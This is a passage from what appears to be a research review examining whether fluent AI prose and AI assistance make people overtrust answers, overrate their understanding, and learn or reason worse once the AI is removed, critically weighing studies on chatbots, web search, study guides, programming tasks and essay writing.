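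The study could have missed a small effect of persuasive wording on calibration. Further analyses, which the researchers hadn't planned in advance, suggested that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. Still, the study is evidence against the idea that more persuasive AI prose necessarily leads to worse decisions.

One reason may be that participants could compare each explanation with the information about the person, and learned after every decision whether they had been right. This let them find out how far to trust the AI, much as the participants in Unkelbach's experiment learned to distrust clear print. Wording may matter more when readers have little else to judge by, as in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, where most people lacked the knowledge to check the answers.

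### Does readability cause confidence?

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) measured how readable people found a text and how confident they were about it. They asked people with a background in computer science to edit abstracts, the short summaries at the start of research papers, for an imaginary conference. Some edited the original abstract of a published paper, while others edited one that GPT-4o had written about the same research. In this part of the study, none of the participants knew who or what had written the abstracts.

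Participants then estimated how likely reviewers were to accept their edited version, on a scale from 0 to 50. Those who had started from an AI-written abstract gave estimates 2.34 points higher on average. They also rated their starting abstract as more readable, at 73.0 out of 100 compared with 67.9 for the human-written ones.

The researchers tested whether readability could explain the extra confidence by doing a mediation analysis, which splits a difference into a part that runs through another variable and a part that doesn't. Among people who edited the same kind of abstract, each extra point of readability went with about 0.22 points more confidence. The calculation is roughly:

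Part that runs through readability: (73.0 − 67.9) × 0.22 ≈ 1.1 points

Part that remains: 2.34 − 1.1 ≈ 1.25 points

So perceived readability accounted for nearly half of the extra confidence, and the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant. But when the researchers also adjusted for gender and education, the remaining difference rose to 2.24 points, almost as large as the original one. The share that readability explains is therefore quite uncertain.

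Even a stable result wouldn't prove that readability caused the confidence. Hazra and colleagues randomly assigned people to AI-written or human-written abstracts, so they can fairly conclude that the kind of abstract affected both ratings. But they didn't randomly assign how readable each person found an abstract, and the calculation would look much the same if something else explained the link between readability and confidence. Someone who knew the topic well might have found the abstract easier to read and also felt more confident about editing it. Confidence could also have influenced the readability ratings, which participants gave after estimating their chances. Someone who had just decided reviewers would like her abstract might have remembered the original as easier to read.

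The AI-written and human-written abstracts may also have differed in emphasis and organisation. Reviewers were about as likely to accept the edited AI-written abstracts (71 per cent) as the edited human-written ones (73 per cent), so the extra confidence didn't reflect better results.

### The "fluency trap" experiment

Zhang and colleagues found that people rated fabrications about as highly as accurate summaries. They take this as confirmation of a "fluency trap", in which people keep trusting polished prose even though AI can now produce it with little effort. But failing to find a difference doesn't show that readers can't tell true from false. The reported p-value of 0.43 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 1.7 points in favour of the fabrications to 0.7 points in favour of the accurate summaries, on a scale from 0 to 10, so the data are compatible with some ability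 to recognise the truth.

The texts in the comparison also differed in topic as well as accuracy. Without any labels or other signals, one group rated an accurate summary about quantum computing, and the other two groups rated fabrications about silk and matcha. People may have found the claims about silk and matcha more believable. The researchers had excluded experts, and readers who know little Chinese history could easily miss invented details such as a "Hua Dynasty". Some participants did say they had judged the texts by how well the writing flowed, which gives some support to the idea of a fluency trap.

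### Trust, felt understanding and comprehension

Wording can clearly change how much people trust an AI answer. The evidence is strongest for expressions of doubt and weaker for persuasive or more readable prose. Much less research distinguishes how well people feel they understand an answer from how well they do.

In the main experiment of *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), 128 people saw charts of how a machine-learning system makes its predictions, with and without a plain-language explanation written by an AI. The explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust in the system by 0.26 points. People with the least experience of such charts gained the most. But Truss and colleagues didn't test whether people interpreted the charts correctly, so it's unclear whether the extra feeling of understanding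 was justified. The explanations also added information to the charts, so wording wasn't the only thing that changed.

In the study of false trust, participants accepted 87 per cent of answers when they said that the reasoning trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Only 56 per cent of those judgments were right. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 36 per cent of answers, and 67 per cent of their judgments were right. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people sometimes treat an explanation they can follow as evidence that the answer is correct.

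Other research finds real gains in comprehension. In 2024, the communication researcher David Markowitz took summaries that scientists had written of their own journal papers for a general audience, and compared them with simpler GPT-4 summaries of the same papers. People understood the research better after reading the AI summaries, and described it in more detail in their own words. They also considered the scientists more credible and trustworthy, though less intelligent. The AI summaries may have differed in content as well as wording, and the results don't show whether the better understanding lasted for weeks. But the results fit McNamara's finding that pupils who know little about a subject learn more from a text that is easier to follow.

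Explanations can also help people understand the AI itself. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people a model's answer to a question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and asked them to predict its answer to a slightly different question, such as one about a sports car. People predicted more accurately when they could read the model's explanation of its first answer. This tests actual understanding, but only of what the model will say. Someone can predict a model's mistake without realising it is one.

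None of these experiments presented the same facts in both clear and clumsy AI prose and then compared how well people felt they understood the facts with how well they could explain them. It is therefore still uncertain whether clear wording makes people overrate their understanding. Clear wording could instead improve both actual understanding and people's sense of it. A student who reads a clear account of how a zipper works would then have good reason to feel that she understands it better.

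## Do people overrate their understanding after using AI?

Students in Chile overrated their understanding more when a chatbot gave them an explanation than when they read the same explanation as ordinary text. Other experiments have found less overconfidence after AI use, or none. The results seem to depend on what researchers compare the chatbot with, and on whether they ask people about work they did with AI or about what they could do alone.

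### The same explanation from a chatbot or on a page

Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, gave 102 university students four general-knowledge questions, such as how zippers work. The researchers had already used ChatGPT-4.5 to write a detailed explanation for each question. Some students put the questions to a customised ChatGPT, which returned the prepared explanations. Others read the same explanations on a screen without knowing where they came from, and a control group got no explanations.

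The students then rated on a seven-point scale how good an explanation they could give, wrote one, and rated what they had written. Ratings fell after the students tried to explain, as usually happens in research on the illusion of explanatory depth. They fell most among the chatbot users, by 0.54 points more than among the readers and 0.90 points more than among the control group. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the comparison with readers, calculated from the standard error, is about 0.05 to 1.03 points. The chatbot therefore probably added to the illusion, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

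*Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint about the experiment, reports that the chatbot users also wrote less accurate explanations than the readers. Two specialists scored the explanations. The averages were 2.47 out of 4 for chatbot users and 2.75 for readers, according to *Estudiar usando ChatGPT genera una falsa sensación de conocimiento*, a November 2026 report in the Argentine newspaper El Día. Chatbot users wrote 43.8 words on average, and readers wrote 59.6. Readers also used more varied vocabulary and stayed closer to the original text. They wrote soon after reading, so part of their advantage may have come from remembering phrases.

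Both groups saw identical wording, so easy prose can't explain the gap between them. It could have contributed to the gap between readers and the control group, which is about 0.36 points based on the figures above. But the readers also had information that the control group lacked, and nobody read a clumsier version of the same text, so the effect of easy prose can't be isolated.

### Why a chatbot might add to the illusion

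Chatbot users may have read less carefully because they could ask again whenever they liked. That would explain why they wrote shorter and less accurate accounts. It would explain their ratings too only if they didn't allow for their careless reading when they predicted how well they would do. This is plausible, since people tend to give too little weight to how they studied.

Beliefs about the source may also have influenced the ChatGPT users. They knew they were using ChatGPT, while the readers didn't know who had written their text. A student who thinks ChatGPT explains things well might assume she has understood its answer. Or she might count its knowledge as partly her own, much as Sloman and Rabb's participants felt they understood a phenomenon better when scientists could explain it. Researchers could test this by telling some readers that ChatGPT wrote the text.

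Asking the question could matter too, as searching did in Eliseev and Marsh's experiments. Typing a question into a chatbot takes less work than searching, but it might still make a student feel that she found the answer herself.

El Día reports that the chatbot users were more confident in their knowledge, which suggests that their first ratings were higher than the readers'. But if both groups began with similar ratings, the chatbot may not have raised confidence at all. The chatbot users' ratings could have fallen further because they noticed that their explanations were worse. They would still have been more overconfident, because they hadn't foreseen how badly they would do, but the remedy would be to help them learn more from the answer.

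The customised chatbot also differed from an ordinary one because it returned prepared texts. A student using an ordinary chatbot could ask why the teeth of a zipper lock together and discover that she had misunderstood. Such follow-up questions might reduce the illusion of understanding, or strengthen it by producing more clear answers.

### A chatbot compared with a web search

Melumad and Yun ran seven experiments comparing AI summaries with web links. In the basic method, participants learned about a practical topic, then wrote advice on it for a friend (Melumad, 2025, *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*). In most of the experiments, they could search or prompt for as long as they wanted.

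The two groups still differed in many ways, so some of the experiments kept part of the situation the same for both. The table combines Melumad's account with details from Hedrih (2026), *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*.

| Experiment | Web group | AI group | What the researchers controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting a vegetable garden, 1,104 people | Google search | ChatGPT | Only the topic |
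| Planting a vegetable garden, 1,979 people | Links to websites | ChatGPT-style summary | The facts, and one query each |
| Leading a healthier lifestyle | Ordinary Google results | Google's AI Overview | The search platform |
| AI answers with links added | Ordinary Google search | A chatbot that also offered web links | Whether people could reach the sources |

People who used AI summaries spent less time learning and wrote shorter, more generic advice that contained fewer facts. They also put less thought into the advice and felt less ownership of it. In an experiment, 1,501 evaluators who didn't know how the writers had learned about the topic found the AI-based advice less helpful, informative and trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025). Adding links to the chatbot's answers didn't solve the problem,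 because people who already had a summary had little motivation to open them.

In the most informative experiment, both groups received the same facts. Google users normally see a wider range of material, which alone could make their advice richer and more varied, but the difference remained in this experiment. The groups' tasks still differed in several ways, since people reading separate websites have to combine the information themselves and may spend longer on it.

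Advice is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. Someone who knows a lot about vegetable gardens might write only three lines because she doesn't care about advising an imaginary friend, and participants weren't paid more for better advice. Hedrih notes that later experiments found the same pattern on topics that mattered to participants personally, which makes lack of interest a less likely explanation.

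Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, tested knowledge more directly. They randomly assigned people to learn about nutrition and meal planning with either ChatGPT or Google for at least ten minutes a day over eight days. They asked the Google group to turn off AI Overviews in each search. The ChatGPT group did worse on average on a final test of multiple-choice and open questions. The gap was clearest on questions that required applying or evaluating what people had learned, such as judging the nutritional quality of two meal plans.

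### How chatbot users can feel they learned less and still be overconfident

Melumad and Yun's chatbot users felt that they had learned less than the Google users did, so an easy answer doesn't always make people feel they have learned more. This doesn't contradict Aslanov and Felmer's Chilean result, because they compared the chatbot with reading, while Melumad and Yun compared it with searching, which can itself make people feel more knowledgeable.

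The studies also measured different things. One person can rate her own knowledge lower than another rates his and still overrate it more. The invented figures below show how the same student might fare under three conditions.

| Invented ratings out of 7 | How well she thinks she can explain | How well she can explain | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After searching the web | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| After asking a chatbot | 5 | 3 | 2 |
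| After reading the chatbot's text on a page | 4.5 | 4 | 0.5 |

A person could feel less knowledgeable after asking a chatbot than after searching, as in Melumad and Yun's experiments, and still overrate their understanding more than they would after reading the same text, as in the study in Chile. To test whether people follow this pattern, researchers would need to include all three conditions in one experiment and compare each person's self-rating with the quality of their explanation.

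Time could also help explain why the results differ. Melumad and Yun's chatbot users spent less time learning and may have taken this as a sign that they had learned less. In Chile, both groups had the same amount of text to read, so the chatbot users had less reason to lower their ratings.

Another possibility is that chatbot users notice when the AI makes choices they would otherwise make themselves. In Mittal and colleagues' experiment, participants kept daily diaries, and those using ChatGPT described having less control over which information they saw and finding it more demanding to keep track of their own learning. An answer can therefore be easy to read and still leave people unsure of what they have missed, which may be why some feel they have learned less.

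### Overrating a score and overrating oneself

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test, with ChatGPT-4o in a panel beside the problems. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message about each problem before answering it. Before and after the task, they estimated how many problems they would solve with ChatGPT, how many they would solve without it, and how many ChatGPT would solve alone.

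| Problems solved, out of 20 | Actual average | Estimate before the task | Estimate after the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants with ChatGPT | 12.98 | 15.96 | 16.50 |
| ChatGPT alone | 13.65 | 16.54 | 17.74 |
| People without AI | 9.45 (an earlier sample) | 11.64 | 11.61 |

Participants with ChatGPT scored about 3.5 points more than people in the earlier sample, but overestimated their own scores by about the same amount. They also overrated how much the AI had helped, since their final estimates imply that it added nearly five points.

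Participants seem to have been wrong mainly about ChatGPT, which they expected to solve about four more problems than it did. They correctly expected their own assisted score to be a little below ChatGPT's. The estimates for ChatGPT alone vary more than a scale from 0 to 20 allows, so their average must include some impossible answers above 20. But the researchers divided participants into four groups by score, and two of those groups, with average estimates of 17.7 and 18.0, show no sign of such answers. Someone who believes that an AI is right nine times out of ten and mostly follows its advice will expect a high score, whether or not she understands the problems. The same estimate could be accurate with a better model.

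Participants' estimates of how many problems they could solve on their own were almost the same before and after using ChatGPT for 20 problems. They may have overrated their own reasoning from the start, since the earlier sample averaged only 9.45. The study is good evidence that people overrate their AI-assisted scores, but not that using AI inflated their view of their own ability. It also didn't test whether they could explain why ChatGPT's answers were right.

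The earlier sample is a weak comparison group because its 3,543 members took the test in a different study and may have differed from the ChatGPT users in other ways. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes a second study that addresses this. Fernandes and colleagues divided 452 people into groups with and without AI, and offered a bonus for estimates that matched actual scores. The AI group again scored higher and overestimated its score. Because of the bonus, lack of effort in estimating is an unlikely explanation for the overestimates.

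Participants were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the first study, their average confidence was 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. On the measure that Steyvers and colleagues used, participants told right answers from wrong ones in about 62 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Dolan reports that most participants copied the question into the chat and accepted the output without much checking, which would give them little basis for judging whether it was right.

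Fernandes and colleagues also found that people with more technical understanding of AI judged their scores less accurately. The correlation between technical understanding and overestimation was 0.21, so differences in understanding account for only about 4 per cent of the variation in overestimation. The other two parts of the AI literacy questionnaire, on critical appraisal and practical use, had no reliable link with overestimation. People also rated their own understanding, and someone who rates herself generously on AI may do the same on logic problems. The result is a reason to doubt that knowing about AI protects people from overconfidence, but it is weak evidence that knowing about AI makes them overconfident.

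### Predicting a test without AI

People may be less prone to overconfidence when asked to predict how they will do without AI. In *AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration* (Ballotti, 2026), students watched a statistics lecture and then practised problems with AI throughout, with AI after a delay, or without AI. They then predicted their scores on a test without assistance. Students who always had AI predicted lower scores than those who never had it. Ballotti's summary gives conflicting accounts of how AI practice affected actual learning, so it is unclear whether their lower expectations were justified.

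Asking people how well they would do alone may remind them to discount the AI's help. That would also fit Fernandes and colleagues' study, in which estimates of unaided performance did not change. The Chilean students rated how well they could explain something they had just read, which may not have prompted the same correction. The tasks also differ, since people practising statistics problems often find out that they are stuck, while someone reading an explanation of a zipper can reach the end without difficulty.

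However, the type of task can't be the whole explanation. In *Generative AI-Assisted Learning*, Lepennetier, Fleury and colleagues (2026) had engineering and computer science students learn how wind turbines work from an 18-page document or by talking to an AI. They measured the illusion of understanding as the gap between students' judgments of their learning and their test scores, and found at most a weak effect for memorised facts and none for transfer to new problems. But Eleftheriou and colleagues did find poor calibration with an ordinary chatbot.

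### Rereading and AI study guides

Ordinary studying also produces overconfidence, so AI isn't necessarily to blame when people overrate their understanding after using it. In a master's thesis at the University of Maryland, *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension*, Klopukh (2026) compared AI study guides with rereading. The experiment's 273 students read six passages of about 900 words each, on subjects such as volcanoes and monetary policy. They read each passage for five minutes and predicted what percentage of questions they would get right on a multiple-choice test.

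They then studied each passage for another five minutes. One group reread it. Another had the passage alongside an outline written by ChatGPT, and a third had the same kind of outline with 20 blanks to fill in from a choice of four answers. All the students predicted their scores again and then took the test.

| Study method | Overconfidence after first reading | Overconfidence after studying |
|---|---|---|
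| Rereading | 5 points | 11 points |
| Passage with a complete AI outline | 8 points | 15 points |
| Passage with a fill-in-the-blank AI outline | 6 points | 6 points |

Overconfidence here is the number of percentage points by which students' predictions exceeded their actual scores. Each student took only one test, so her overconfidence could rise only if her prediction rose. It rose by a similar amount in the rereading group and the complete AI outline group, and the two groups did not differ reliably at the end. Going over familiar material again was apparently enough to make students more confident, whether or not an AI had written some of it.

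Filling in the blanks seems to have prevented the increase by showing students what they didn't know. On the volcano passage, those who did this completed an average of 15 blanks and got 11 right. Their predicted score fell slightly, from 56 to 54 per cent, while students who reread the passage raised their prediction from 57 to 66 per cent. Both groups actually scored only a little over 40 per cent.

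Filling in the blanks made students' predictions more accurate but didn't improve their overall test scores, which were about the same with all three methods. Students who filled in the blanks did remember more of the facts the blanks covered than students who got the complete outline. They could look at the passage while choosing each word, which was easier than recalling it from memory. They also took the test in the same session, and a delayed test might show a larger benefit. Students enjoyed the complete outline most, but it left them as overconfident as rereading did.

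### Students who rely heavily on AI

Reports can easily mix randomised and correlational results, as an experiment at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea shows. Asia Research News' *Uncovering Multidimensional Effects of Generative AI on Learning* describes how Somi Joo, Changjun Lee and Daeho Lee studied 88 university students answering high-school-level questions. They divided learning into understanding a concept, solving problems and reviewing the results, and randomly assigned students to use GPT-4o at different stages.

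Students who used AI while solving problems scored higher on a later test than those who used it while learning the concept. Because the researchers randomly assigned when students used AI, the result is evidence that timing mattered. They suggest that the AI's hints and summaries reduced unnecessary mental effort, which would fit research showing that beginners benefit from worked examples. But the report mentions no group that worked without AI, so the result doesn't show that AI improved learning in either group.

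Among students who used AI to solve problems, those who usually relied on it heavily tended to score lower, but they also felt that they had learned more and were more satisfied. The researchers attribute this to a "learning illusion" created by the AI's clear, well-organised answers.

That may be true, but the researchers didn't assign students to be more or less reliant on AI. Students who find a subject difficult may both use AI more and score lower. People who like AI may also feel they learn more from any session with it. With only 88 students spread across the stages, a few unusual students could considerably change a correlation within one group. To find out whether heavy reliance causes the illusion, researchers would need to randomly vary how much of the work students hand over to AI, ask them to predict their scores, and then test them without it.

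## In controlled experiments, do people remember less and reason worse once the AI is gone?

In several recent experiments, people who practised with AI did better while they had it and worse when they then worked without it. Most of these experiments tested people within minutes of taking the AI away, so they are better evidence of immediate harm than of lasting harm. A few other experiments found no harm, and one found a benefit.

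### What a test without AI can show

In the basic design, researchers randomly assign people to practise with or without AI, then give both groups the same test without AI. Only this test measures what people in the AI group can do alone, because their practice scores also reflect the AI's help.

A test straight after practice can show that people took in less while working, but low scores may also reflect a passing reaction, such as annoyance at losing the AI. A worse study method can even produce higher scores at first, as rereading did on the five-minute test in Roediger and Karpicke's experiments. A test days or weeks later is better evidence of learning, though people may study or look things up in the meantime. Testing the same people at both times shows whether one group forgets faster, but the first test also gives them practice at recall.

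Most researchers randomly assign whether people have AI but let them decide how to use it. Comparisons between people who use it differently are therefore only correlational, as with the Korean students who relied heavily on AI.

### Students who could not recall their own code

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave first-year computer science students 30 minutes to complete three short C programs. Some students had ChatGPT, and others had Google search with its AI features turned off. Afterwards, without seeing their code, the students answered ten open-ended questions, some about general programming concepts and others about details of what they had submitted. They answered the same questions again 48 hours later. The analysis covers 55 students.

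| Average result | With ChatGPT | With Google |
|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 89% | 69% |
| Recall immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Time spent on the programs | 16 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Share of the code students considered their own | 45% | 81% |

The immediate gap in recall was 12 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 21 points, calculated from the reported test statistic. The gap hardly changed over the next two days, and the rate of forgetting did not differ reliably between the groups. The ChatGPT users therefore seem to have taken in less while they were working or, in the Bjorks' terms, built up less storage strength. But both groups forgot so little in 48 hours that the study could easily have missed a difference in forgetting rates, and the first quiz may have helped both groups remember.

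Immediately after the task, 85 per cent of the Google users could accurately recall a line of code they had submitted, compared with 48 per cent of the ChatGPT users. Some of the ChatGPT users had probably never written a line, since 15 of the 29 pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the solution. The other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. Forgetting pasted code matters if a student later has to fix it, but it doesn't mean the student knows less about C.

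The Google users may also have remembered more because they worked longer. Bergh and Vassar chose not to adjust for time because saving time is part of ChatGPT's effect. Their results therefore apply to students who stop when the program works. Students who used the eight minutes they saved to explain the code to themselves might do better.

Students' ratings of their own effort suggest that time isn't the whole explanation. Both groups found the later programs harder than the first, but the Google users' reported effort rose more, while the ChatGPT users apparently didn't have to work much harder.

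People may remember even less when the AI does more. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a study by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website with either a chatbot or a coding agent, which can write and change the files itself. The students who used an agent scored substantially lower on questions about what was in their code and what it was for.

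### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people also stop trying. It reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited online.

The first two experiments used fraction problems, such as (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the solution. After 11 or 12 problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone solved three more alone. In the third experiment, people answered questions about pairs of short texts, five with AI and three without. Each session lasted about 13 to 15 minutes, so people had the AI for roughly ten minutes.

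People could skip any problem. Their pay didn't depend on their answers, and there was no penalty for a wrong one, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up. The table gives the results on the final three problems, with effects in standard deviations.

| Test without AI | Solved: AI group | Solved: no-AI group | Effect on solving | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: no-AI group | Effect on skipping |
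|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (305 analysed) | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% | 0.27 |
| Fractions, second experiment (585) | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% | 0.10 |
| Reading (168) | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% | 0.42 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment. Skipped problems count as unsolved, so skipping accounts for part of the lower scores, including about half of the gap in both fraction experiments. The rest came from wrong answers, so the AI group also made more mistakes on the problems they attempted.

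Liu and colleagues' first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people in the AI group could get those answers from the AI. They excluded 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had AI, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on a short test before anyone had AI, and removed similar shares of both groups. The gap in problems solved was 6 points, compared with 17 in the first experiment. The second experiment was also the largest, so it gives the better estimate for fractions. The gap remained among people who had solved all three problems on the early test.

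The researchers also considered whether people did worse because the screen had suddenly changed. In the second experiment, the no-AI group had a sidebar of worked examples they had already seen, which disappeared when the other group lost the AI. In the reading experiment, the no-AI group's sidebar contained general tips. This made the change on the screen similar for both groups, but losing a few familiar examples is much less frustrating than losing a tool that answers every question.

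The people who worked alone may have done better on the test because they were better prepared, even if AI damaged no one's ability. They had just practised solving fraction problems, and the first test problem was identical to one of the practice problems. Anyone who gave a wrong answer during practice also saw the correct solution, and people without AI gave more wrong answers, so they saw more of these solutions.

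Missed practice could also explain some of the skipping, since people are more likely to skip problems they find hard. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds may come to expect that speed, so working alone feels more tiring. They also suggest that these people have fewer chances to find out what they can do by themselves. The experiments didn't test either of these explanations directly. People might also persist longer in an exam that matters to them.

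The second experiment also asked people in the AI group how they had used it.

| Use of AI during practice | People | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| No AI available | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as those who never had AI, which suggests that the harm comes from taking answers. But the table also shows that this comparison is unreliable. The 37 people who ignored the AI practised much like the no-AI group, yet their solve rate on the final problems was 12 percentage points higher. Working alone can't explain that difference, so they were probably better at fractions or more motivated. Those who asked for direct answers may have been worse at fractions or less motivated. All the groups scored similarly on the early test,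 but it had only three easy problems, so it couldn't measure ability well.

The same caution applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles. People who had requested AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't.

### Developers learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. Everyone had instructions and web search, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. The developers had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

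The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research. The paper itself reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The effect is fairly large, at 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The time saved was small partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI.

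The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical developer with AI. Some were typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio runs tasks, which the quiz tested. Shen and Tamkin think developers learned by fixing these errors themselves. This would make the errors a desirable difficulty, since the developers knew enough Python to fix them.

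Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the developers' screens and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How developers used the AI | People | Quiz score | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
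| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had the AI write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had the AI check and fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The twelve developers in the first three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33 per cent. The groups are tiny. The developers also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or capable. Still, the pattern resembles the one among people who asked for hints about fractions.

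The extra effort of copying code by hand, like that of reading an awkward font, doesn't seem to help people learn. Nine developers who typed out the AI's code took longer than nine who pasted it in, but the two groups had similar quiz scores.

The developers with AI found the tasks easier than the other group did but reported learning less, so they don't seem to have mistaken ease for learning. Some said afterwards that they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention to the details of Trio.

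In Shen and Tamkin's early trials on one recruitment website, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, sometimes even after explicit warnings. The researchers switched to another website and checked screen recordings. Other online experiments could have the same problem. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use outside tools, but if some people in their no-AI group secretly used a chatbot throughout, they would have done well on the final problems too, and losing the AI would have seemed to hurt performance more than it did.

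### Essays and brain recordings

Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment in this area, which is also among the weakest. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, they recorded people's brain activity as they wrote essays and argued that relying on AI builds up a "cognitive debt". The 54 participants, mostly college students from the Boston area, wrote with GPT-4o, a search engine or no tools, according to the news site The Decoder. They wrote three essays over four months, with 20 minutes for each. Eighteen returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used AI wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with AI.

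The AI users were worst at quoting from their own essays and felt the least ownership of them. Scalp electrodes also picked up weaker links between signals from different parts of their brains. These effects did not fully disappear when the AI users wrote without AI in the fourth session.

In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) raise serious doubts about the statistics used by Kosmyna and colleagues. They calculate that a study of this kind would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 analyses of the brain data, and it isn't clear how they corrected for the false positives that so many tests produce. They also counted a link as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer such links did not necessarily have less brain activity. Even a real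 reduction in activity could reflect lower motivation or a different way of working.

The fourth session is the most relevant to whether an effect lasts, but its results are inconsistent. The paper reports in one place that people who had switched from AI to writing alone quoted more accurately than those who had switched the other way, and reports the reverse in another. By then the AI users had spent only about an hour writing with AI in the study, so the experiment is poor evidence about years of use.

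The finding about quotations is more believable because it resembles what happened with students' code. But people can understand an argument without remembering its exact wording, and an AI's sentences may be harder to quote because they are more complex. The researchers also asked participants about the arguments in their essays, which would have been a better test of understanding, but didn't report the results.

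*Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024), an earlier experiment, tested reasoning instead of memory. In it, 91 university students researched nanoparticles in sunscreen with either ChatGPT-3.5 or Google, then made a recommendation and justified it. The ChatGPT users found the work less mentally demanding, but their reasoning was weaker. The task took only 20 minutes, according to PsyPost. The study measured how well students reasoned about the subject they had just researched, so it doesn't show that using ChatGPT made them worse at reasoning about anything else.

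### Experiments that found no cost, or a benefit

AI help doesn't always lower later scores. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners learned to program with or without Codex, an early AI system that writes code. A day later, the Codex group scored 61 per cent on writing new code without AI, and the other group scored 63 per cent. Scores for modifying existing code were also nearly equal. The comparison excludes topics on which a learner had completed less than half of the practice.

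*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such trials, describes an even more favourable result from Contractor and Reyes, who gave some of 211 participants an AI assistant and supervised the tests. Access to the assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. The gains were greatest among people who used the assistant to explain concepts, while people who used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another trial, with 117 people, ChatGPT improved essays but had no detectable effect on how much people learned.

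The result from Contractor and Reyes deserves at least as much weight as the immediate losses among people solving fraction problems, because the benefit lasted a week and the researchers watched for cheating. The benefit also makes sense if the assistant explained things people would otherwise have struggled to understand. The adults in Liu and colleagues' experiments already knew some arithmetic and mainly needed practice, so explanations would help them less and skipping the work would do them more harm. Trials in real courses can show which situation is more common.

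### Which kind of ease lowers scores?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of easy wording, because none compared clear and clumsy versions of the same AI answers. But in some of them, easy wording is unlikely to explain the losses. Someone who types "answer?" and copies 11/20 has almost nothing to read, so easy wording can't explain much of why she later does worse at fractions. She has skipped the calculation, which is an example of easy completion. She also had help that the no-AI group lacked, so the experiment changed access to information as well.

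The two programming experiments come somewhat closer to isolating the effect of easy completion, because people without AI could still search the web. They had to do more to find information, but the bigger difference was probably that the AI could write the code. Developers who asked for explanations read more AI prose than those who only asked for code, and they scored higher, though they may have been stronger from the start. If clear prose were the main problem, one would expect them to score lower.

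The essay experiment is weak evidence in the same direction. People who used a search engine quoted their own essays about as well as people who had no tools. Searching made material easier to find, but they still had to write the essay. With only 18 people in each group, the study could have missed a real difference.

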